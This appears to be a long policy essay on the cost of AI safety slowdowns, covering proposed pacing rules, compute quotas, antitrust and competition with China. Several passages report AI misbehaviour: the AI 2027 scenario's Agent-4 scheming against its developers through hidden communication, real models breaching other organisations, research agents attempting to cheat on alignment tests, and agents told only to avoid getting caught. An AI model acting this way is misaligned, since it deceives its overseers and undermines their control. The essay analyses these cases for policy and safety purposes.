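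Comparing scores from before and after the pauses is even less reliable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. The new tests, perhaps together with different settings, created that eight-point gap, and a change that large would hide any effect of OpenAI's pauses on its position.

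While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model than Gemini 4 Carbon. Running Gemini 4 Carbon through the index cost $7.76 per task, about six times as much as Sol. OpenAI lost sales of Astra, but customers with simpler work had little reason to leave.

Meta's position is harder to interpret. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Muse Wonder later scored nine points below Carbon, although it did better on knowledge work. If a short delay lowers a score by a point or two, a nine-point gap must have other causes. Meta also differs from Google in its staff, data, methods and customers, any of which could matter more than the delay.

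### Revenue, investors and recruits

OpenAI's reported revenue shows no decline, but the figures are unreliable. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion on 13 August, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. If both figures were accurate and comparable, revenue would have been growing nearly 80-fold a year, compared with three- to fourfold previously. The two reports probably counted different things or described dates further apart than their publication dates.

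Even if the rise is accurate, it would not show that the pauses were harmless. OpenAI released Astra between those two dates, and a new flagship can bring in customers faster than a training pause drives them away. Neither figure can include revenue from a model that does not exist yet or that OpenAI chose not to release.

Usage can respond faster than revenue. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, publishes rankings of the models by how much those developers use them. A single day's figure is a poor measure of competitive strength because a launch or a temporary discount can change it. Large customers also often buy directly from the companies that make the models, and the rankings don't include that usage.

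Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced its six-week delay, 11 days after their stock market debut. Newly listed shares can move sharply for many reasons, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. But it is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that the delay would make Anthropic fall behind the leaders.

Caution may also help a company recruit. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which this advantage pressures competitors to copy responsible practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

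If Amodei is right, a count of lost training days overstates how far restraint sets a company back, because better staff make up for some of the delay. But this is his own recollection, and he is the chief executive of a company that benefits from the story. He also thinks the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, so it would be weakest for a careful developer that had already fallen behind.

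### Safety grades and capability

Grades for companies' overall safety practices allow a broader comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai also got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

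| Company | Safety grade, December 2025 | Score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 58 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 57 |
| Google | C | 59 |
| Meta | D | 50 |

The companies with better safety grades also had more capable models, which is the opposite of what a very large safety tax would produce. The best Chinese model, which scored 47 in late November, fits this pattern. Among the three leading companies, the one with the lowest grade had the highest score, but only by a point or two.

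With four companies, the same one would have both the lowest grade and the lowest score by chance one time in four. Adding the Chinese companies provides little evidence about whether better safety practices would have slowed them down, because they also have far fewer advanced chips.

Differences in revenue can produce this pattern even if safety is expensive. Suppose a thorough safety programme costs $1 billion a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 2 percent of it on the programme, while a company with $2 billion would have to spend half. The richer company can then have both the better safety grade and the better model, even if spending that $1 billion on research would have improved its model further. Showing whether safety work slows a company down would require comparing it with the same company without that work, which nobody can observe.

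Success can also lead to caution. A developer with a strong product has more revenue to spend on safety and more to lose from a scandal, and it may feel freer to wait when something goes wrong than a company that fears losing its last customers.

The grades depend on how much a company discloses as well as how safe its models are. Information sharing is one of the graded areas, and in the others experts can give credit only for practices they know about. Two companies with identical tests could get different grades if only one published its results. Publishing a report takes much less computing power than running a monitor on every agent, so a company can improve part of its grade without slowing down much.

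The December grades also predate every slowdown described here. They show that a company could have both a reputation for safety and strong models, but not whether an 11-day pause or a six-week delay set a company back.

### What a few months of results cannot show

Models released in September and October depended largely on training done before the pauses. The effect of Anthropic's latest delay will take longer to appear. If pretraining starts in January, it will take weeks or months, and post-training and safety tests will follow. Customers could hardly notice a delayed release before spring 2027, and might not until well after that.

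There is also no clean comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, Meta reported a delay of its own, and Google released Carbon in stages. When several competitors slow down at about the same time, their ranking can stay the same even if all of them lose months of progress. A stable ranking would be evidence that companies can slow down without losing their position when competitors do the same, but it would be little evidence of how far a company would fall behind if it stopped alone.

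Companies can't easily tell which of these situations they are in. OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

The slowdowns were also too short to show what a lasting restriction would do. During an 11-day pause, researchers can analyse old results and prepare the next run, and much of this work saves time later. After six months, they would have less useful preparation left to do, and customers would have had time to switch. Multiplying the apparent setback from an 11-day pause by 16 could therefore seriously underestimate the setback from a six-month one.

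The first substantial test will be the model that Anthropic pretrains after January. Researchers could compare its release date and its scores on Epoch's index with those of OpenAI's and Google's models from the same period, provided that the index keeps the same tests. The effect of a six-week setback would still be hard to isolate. The lead on the index has changed about every seven weeks, so the leaders could overtake one another in that time for reasons unrelated to the delay.

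## Can rules or agreements remove the advantage of going faster?

A company that delays a model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath* compares this problem to shops closing for a weekly day of rest. A shop that closes alone loses business, but if every shop closes, customers come on another day and each shop keeps its share.

The same reasoning applies to the alignment tax. A developer that diverts 20 percent of its computing power to safety falls about 30 days behind at 15-fold annual growth. If every developer diverts 20 percent, they all still pay for the safety work and customers wait about a month longer for better models, but the developers stay in the same order.

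For a common rule to have this effect, it needs a limit that people can measure, a way to verify that companies respect it, and coverage of every serious rival. It also needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. If breaking the rule is worth *G* to a company and inspectors catch a breach with probability *q*, a fine *F* deters it only when

*q* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer gains $200 million by using a new model too early, and inspectors catch one breach in four. The fine then has to exceed $800 million to outweigh the gain on average.

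### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes five principles for a US federal law, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes in some detail:

- Companies assess the risks before they train, use or sell a frontier model, and publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. A regulator can block the release of a model that is too dangerous.
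- Independent evaluators work inside each company with an employee's level of access, much as bank supervisors do.
- For its first 60 to 90 days, a significantly more powerful model may not help improve later models. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work gets narrow exceptions.
- Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to capping the computing power that companies spend on capabilities, and wants an agency to set the thresholds.

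The waiting period and the thresholds limit the pace of research directly. The other principles mainly help outsiders find out what companies are doing, although a blocked release would also delay sales.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Anthropic has recently finished a new model about every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait means researchers use the previous model a third of the time, while a 90-day wait keeps them at least two models behind. The table shows how much each wait would slow research compared with using new models immediately, including a nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

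| Wait | If each model makes research 10% faster | If each makes it 50% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower | 11% slower |
| 60 days | 13% slower | 43% slower |
| 90 days | 18% slower | 58% slower |
| 9 months | 46% slower | 93% slower |

The left-hand case is more realistic. Gains of 10 percent per model would make research 2.3 times as fast after a year, while gains of 50 percent would make it more than 30 times as fast. The figures for long waits are probably too high, because slower research would also make new models arrive less often, so the same wait would hold back fewer of them.

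A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that this could win over people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development, because if they are right, the rule will slow research very little.

Enforcement would be harder than counting days, because someone has to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in shared training software is helping to build its successor, and whether an experiment counts as safety work. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements, but would drop the safety exceptions if they proved too easy for companies to abuse.

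Mowshowitz doubts that the requirements for risk reports and testing would have much effect, since a company could write a report that satisfies the law without changing what it does. He supports embedded evaluators but says that companies, partly to protect intellectual property, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. A waiting period depends on that access because it mostly restricts activity inside the company.

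### OpenAI's perplexity threshold

OpenAI proposes to limit how capable models become until oversight improves. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a pretraining measure the company has begun to publish.

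For a text of *N* tokens that the model has not seen in training,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the right tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity is 0.92, and its perplexity is e^0.92, or 2.5.

The table gives the values that OpenAI published and the perplexities they imply, again assuming natural logarithms.

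| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This condition addresses a real cause of the problem, because models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. But he doesn't give a number for the limit or a test the new monitor would have to pass.

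He also lists four weaknesses of the measure. One is that developers train on different data and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which it would be unlikely to share with competitors. Mowshowitz adds that models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first might score 0.8 and the second 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, but the developers would still need to test on the same text.

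Another weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at 0.76, so a regulator could not say exactly which danger a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover such gains.

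Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It cannot be zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. A model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of its avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Equal drops in loss could therefore represent very different gains in intelligence.

A legal limit would also reward companies for making their models look less capable than they are. A developer could do this by choosing a test text that its model predicts badly, so an outside evaluator would have to choose the text and run the test on unreleased models.

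Despite these problems, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits, according to Mowshowitz. One of her colleagues thought it a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips would not capture.

The leading company also gives up more under a threshold than under a waiting period. It can stay ahead if every company waits 60 days after each advance. But if every company has to stop at the same level until the monitoring milestone is met, a follower six months behind catches up unless that happens within six months. The leader therefore has more reason to cheat under a threshold, or to argue that the milestone has been met.

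UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal therefore includes a possible measure but no penalty, and it covers only developers that choose to join.

### Rationing computing power

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used in his race model, has published the most detailed plan for enforcement. The plan's simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies may use their computing power only to serve existing models to customers. This would let them keep earning money while regulators prepared something better.

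Under its next option, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. For a company that had been spending half its computing power on capabilities, this would be a tenfold cut. By the earlier formula, that cut alone would delay the company by about 310 days, and the delay would grow as it ran fewer experiments.

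Auditors can count chips more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay for the research and give it to all its competitors. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models because publication would reveal how those models work. The plan starts with a safety share of about 5 percent while regulators learn how much companies need to keep secret.

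Companies would look for other ways around the limit. A company could sell computing power to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. The plan would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' use of their models.

A third option is to use the nine-month wait in the table above instead of these quotas. The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below about 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster by becoming safer, for instance by choosing a design whose reasoning people can read.

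A monthly limit of 1 percent is extremely high compared with other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI Futures Project derived the 1 percent from an assumed total risk of 40 percent with three companies. If the companies' risks are independent, the total reaches 40 percent in about 17 months. Spreading the same risk over 30 months would require a limit of about 0.6 percent. Nobody has shown that assessors can distinguish 0.6 percent from 1 percent, so this option has the weakest measurement even though its target is the best.

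### What binds developers now

Existing rules mostly concern disclosure, risk management and sales. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

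The EU has stronger powers. Its 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a model's withdrawal from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter the breach in the earlier example.

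However, that penalty enforces safety duties, none of which sets a maximum speed. A company that meets them can train its next model as soon as it likes.

US state laws are narrower. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says several recent ones require companies to publish their safety practices, and argues that transparency is no longer enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to report critical safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a waiting period or a limit on capability.

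A $1 million fine would not deter a company from taking a shortcut worth $200 million, even if inspectors caught every breach. Companies can also treat such laws as paperwork. Mowshowitz gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

Amodei wants any federal law to let states pass stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm even if they comply with it. A weak federal law would then do less damage, because it would not override stronger rules elsewhere.

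### Would China overtake?

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei called for one in September. He said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explained that Trump saw AI as a contest with China that called for minimal regulation, and that Congress was divided and inactive. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord.

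Amodei has accepted some cooperation, praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline helps governments respond to accidents, but it does not slow development.

Any new law would probably have to wait for the Congress elected in November, which first meets in January 2027. Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further than pacing and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

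The objection about China is serious because a US law would not bind Chinese developers, who include some of the closest competitors. But these developers draw on American models, so ChinaTalk expects that restricting US companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might barely change the gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for American models to learn from.

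The earlier equation for copying shows how much slowing the lead could bear. If *u* is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one, the gap settles at

(*u* − *c*)/*k*

months of progress at the old speed. With the same invented values as before (0.6 for the follower's own speed and 0.06 for copying), the gap is 6.7 months at full speed. It shrinks to 3.3 if the leader slows by 20 percent, and disappears if the leader slows by 40 percent. If better defences halve the rate of copying, a leader that slows by 20 percent keeps the full 6.7 months. A modest slowdown combined with protection against distillation and theft could thus preserve the lead, while a drastic one would need China to slow down too.

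The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. The United States could use part of that year to work on safety, then speed up again if China came too close. This would work only if the United States noticed China's progress in time, and safety standards would be hard to maintain during a hurried restart.

China might also choose to slow down for its own safety, but the first reaction was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times newspaper calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei gives China some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wants China's cooperation on safety but also wants to keep advanced chips away from it.

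### Antitrust law and the protection of incumbents

Companies could agree on limits without a law, but US antitrust law makes this risky. If competitors agree to delay their products, a court may treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe structures.

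Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Altman thinks companies can begin without an exemption from antitrust law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. They may mean different steps. Each company can hire auditors or write a safety case, a documented argument that a training run is safe, without any agreement with its rivals. Agreeing on a release date or a limit on training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A statute avoids the problem because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private deal.

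Even a lawful rule may protect the companies that helped to write it. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that critics saw it as new support for the accusation. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry.

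How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. An audit that costs every developer $20 million is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for a small one. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier doesn't slow a newcomer until it catches up. A quota that takes the same percentage of every company's computing power still leaves the largest company with the most for research.

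*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says a rule should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage or create an agency that could concentrate power in a few companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm, partly because governments may implement it badly, and they recommend preparing the tools for it first.

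### Regulators' mistakes and a sudden jump

A regulator can set a threshold too low and block useful models, or too high and approve dangerous ones. It can also favour a company for political reasons. AI Futures Project considers favouritism a particular danger for limits based on estimated risk, because bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove. A rule requiring every company to use 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers leaves officials less room for favouritism, but it treats careful and reckless companies alike.

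Delay can also lead to a sudden jump in capability. If companies freeze the size of their training runs for a year while the world's computing capacity grows fivefold, they can start runs five times as large when the freeze ends. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, that is about seven months of progress in one step, and safety researchers would have little time to study the models in between. Requiring companies to use the extra chips to serve customers would not prevent this if they could switch those chips to training afterward.

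The danger grows with the length of the freeze. AI Futures Project considers it a smaller problem for a US rule that gains at most about a year than for an international agreement that might last decades. Raising the limits gradually would help, because developers would then use the additional computing power in smaller steps.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a more drastic proposal, from more than two dozen researchers, to stop for perhaps ten years the production of chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for training. Customers would get more AI services each year, but the computing power available for a sudden training race would not grow. The plan relies on a few companies controlling most of the chip supply chain, so it would fail if a country outside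 the agreement learned to make competitive training chips.

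## Does shaping AI behaviour in training still help if others do not do it?

Shared limits on AI development may come too late or leave some developers out. A careful developer would then control only its own models, but it could still train them to behave well. It could write down the principles a model should follow, train the model on examples that fit them, give it a consistent character, and reward it for admitting mistakes and uncertainty.

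Training one company's models to behave well could make the future safer in three ways, even though it doesn't restrain other companies' models. First, the careful developer could get ahead and use its lead to solve safety problems before anyone else builds equally powerful AI. Second, it could make its methods so cheap that rivals adopt them. Third, its models could protect people from badly behaved ones. The first requires the developer to be ahead, but the second can work even if it is somewhat behind. For the third, how far behind it can be depends on the kind of harm.

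### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a three-month lead can stop for three months before a rival draws level. A six-week delay uses nearly half of that. If the developer slows down instead of stopping, its lead lasts

*L*/(1 − *u*)

months, where *L* is the lead in months and *u* is the developer's speed as a fraction of its rival's. At half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months. At 90 percent, it lasts two and a half years. Leads at the frontier are rarely longer than a few months, so this approach suits safety work that slows a developer slightly much better than work that requires a long stop.

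*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how quickly a lead could disappear. The American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The researchers cut off the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, question the copies separately, and find that their answers contradict each other. They then replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English.

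Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. If DeepCent worked at Agent-4's speed, OpenBrain would lose its lead after 2/(1 − 20/70), or 2.8 months, according to the formula. In the story, the lead is gone by December, about two months after the vote. OpenBrain regains it only after the US president forces five trailing American companies to end their projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

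In their story, Kokotajlo and colleagues looked for the most likely path from the crisis to an outcome in which people stay in control, and they do not recommend the path they found. Even on that path, a two-month lead was not enough without government force. A story can't show that a real slowdown would go this way.

OpenBrain also found the problem in time to act, but real developers may not. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the incidents in which its models had breached other organisations and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A developer that can't detect a problem doesn't know when to use its lead and might exhaust it before the dangerous model exists.

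### The race to the top

In Amodei's "Race to the Top", a company can pressure rivals by winning recruits with responsible practices. He thinks customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on rivals. The company can also publish safety methods for others to use and share its risk analyses so that the public can oversee the industry better. Amodei says explicitly that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

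This approach can work for a company that isn't first, although Amodei expects such a company to have less influence. The company has to stay close enough to the frontier that talented people consider working there and competitors notice when they join. Its methods also have to be ready before rivals train the models that need them. A company one model behind could meet both conditions, but not if customers and recruits had stopped considering it.

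The practice of embedding evaluators in AI companies has recently spread, though incompletely. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit them, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry, but the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Commitments to stop development weakened at both companies instead of spreading. These few cases suggest that companies copy a practice more readily when it doesn't delay their models.

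Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes competitors to speed up as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers what Anthropic calls the top standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think it would be enough for every company to reach it. If a company can set an example on safety from second place, its influence on others is a weaker reason to be first.

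He also worries that the hiring evidence could mislead competitors about how much the practice matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise it even if it had little to do with their decision. The effect on competitors could still be good, but it might fade once they noticed that the practice didn't help them hire.

Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more influence a company gains by being first rather than second. Suppose being first gets every rival to adopt better monitoring but brings dangerous AI three months closer. To justify leading, the company would have to believe that the monitoring reduces risk more than three more months of safety research would. Amodei cites Anthropic's record in support of his strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved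 without it.

### Automated alignment research

Rivals have less reason to refuse a safety method if it puts them at almost no disadvantage. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such methods. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct the failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

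An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the test data, and a separate AI monitor checked the code before each run.

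For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answered honestly in 40 percent of cases before training and 91 percent afterward, the method closed 85 percent of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if just one test showed no improvement. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A method that caused losses too small for these tests to detect could still pass.

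According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents passed the best human idea on these after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but as a reason to let agents search for promising methods that people then refine.

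The agents cost roughly $4 an hour each, so running five of them for the full 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips used for training. One human researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, costs $1,200 for eight hours.

Anthropic then tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. It tried over 50 methods, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. If this works generally, both the development tax and the time between pretraining and release could fall sharply. Anthropic also published the software that runs the agents, so competitors can use it on their own models.

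These savings apply to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98 percent of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same one. Some rare or recent failures have no benchmark, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make agents more capable. Automated research could therefore make familiar problems easy to fix but leave the hardest part of the alignment tax unchanged.

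A monitor found that the agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. A developer whose models' reasoning is harder to read would have more trouble trusting the agents' results.

### Defence by copying the attacker's strategy

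Well-behaved AI might also protect people from AI whose developers took less care, and Amodei expects it to be among the best tools for doing so. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) makes a more general argument. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous one and gain about as much. Influence here means something like money, which its owner can later use for many purposes.

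Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. If the unaligned AI grows by building chip factories, the people can build them too. If both sides double their resources every year, the unaligned AI's share stays at 1 percent, even though nobody has corrected or destroyed it.

A single delay weakens the argument only slightly. If the people's resources stop growing for a year while the unaligned AI's double, their share falls only from 99 to 98 percent. Permanently slower growth does more harm. If their resources grow by 50 percent a year while the AI's double, the two sides are equal after 16 years. If theirs grow by 90 percent a year, this takes about 90 years. These figures depend on the starting split, and there would be much less room for delay if careless developers built half of all AI.

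Christiano describes ways the assumption could fail. People who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does will put fewer resources into long-run influence, although he thinks this might give the AI only a one-time advantage. He also worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. People also need food, clean air and a habitable climate, and a machine might not, so an AI could threaten them in ways they can't threaten it.

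Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano, saw a conflict between keeping AI correctable and keeping it competitive. A correctable AI respects its user's wishes, even mistaken ones. If the user can't understand a subtle strategy that an unaligned AI is following, they may never approve it for their own AI.

Christiano replied that the user could give a broad instruction, such as to make money while keeping the user in control of it. The AI could then plan in ways the user would not have thought of. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier case for safety relied on much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that those examples described one step in training, and the finished AI should follow what the user would want after reflection. Another participant, riceissa, pointed out that people might dislike what their more reflective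 selves would choose.

An AI that asks its user about every step depends less on good dispositions, but it acts slowly. An AI that carries out a broad instruction can keep up with unaligned rivals, but its user relies on it to interpret the instruction well. Training good behaviour is therefore most valuable when an AI has to act quickly, which is also when people have the least time to check whether the training worked.

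### Whether attack is easier than defence

Copying a destructive strategy doesn't protect against it. If one group can release a dangerous virus, a second group with the same ability can't undo the damage by releasing another. Well-behaved AI can protect people from this kind of threat only if defence is not much harder than attack.

In computer security, defenders have some real advantages. They can examine their own code, fix a flaw once for every customer, and get early access to new models. But an attacker needs only one success. If defences stop 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

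1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 percent

The calculation favours attackers because it assumes defenders learn nothing from the attempts they stop. Later attempts become harder if defenders can close each weakness after the first attack, but this does not help if an attacker can do irreversible harm before anyone reacts.

Timing matters as well as skill. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and companies need two months to fix the flaws it finds. If defenders get such a model three months before attackers do, they can finish the repairs in time. If they get it a month after the attackers, the flaws stay open to attack for three months. A lag that would barely change the long-run balance of resources could be disastrous for security.

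Vaccines and other physical defences generally take longer to produce and distribute than software updates, so defenders need more warning. Well-behaved models are therefore more likely to protect adequately against hacking than against engineered diseases, where restricting access to dangerous capabilities matters more.

### Selection against restraint

Even good defences may not last if restrained AI systems keep losing customers to less restrained ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can operate on AI because systems vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The less restrained agent can do everything the other can and more, so Hendrycks expects it generally to do better. He argues that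 if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. If less restrained systems spread faster by a proportion *s* in each generation, the ratio of restrained to less restrained systems after *n* generations is

starting ratio / (1 + *s*)^*n*

Suppose that restrained systems start with 90 percent of the market and that a new generation appears every six weeks. If less restrained systems have a 5 percent advantage per generation, they reach half the market after 45 generations, or about five years. With a 20 percent advantage, they reach it in 17 months. Keeping the alignment tax small therefore delays this shift, even if selection never stops.

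People can also change which traits selection favours. If customers or regulators remove a tenth of the less restrained systems in each generation, a 5 percent advantage becomes a disadvantage, since 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1. Removing a tenth isn't enough to offset a 20 percent advantage. Dogs are tamer than wolves partly because people chose which animals to breed, and companies likewise choose which models to keep. This reply to Hendrycks weakens as AI takes over the design of new models, because people then make fewer of the choices.

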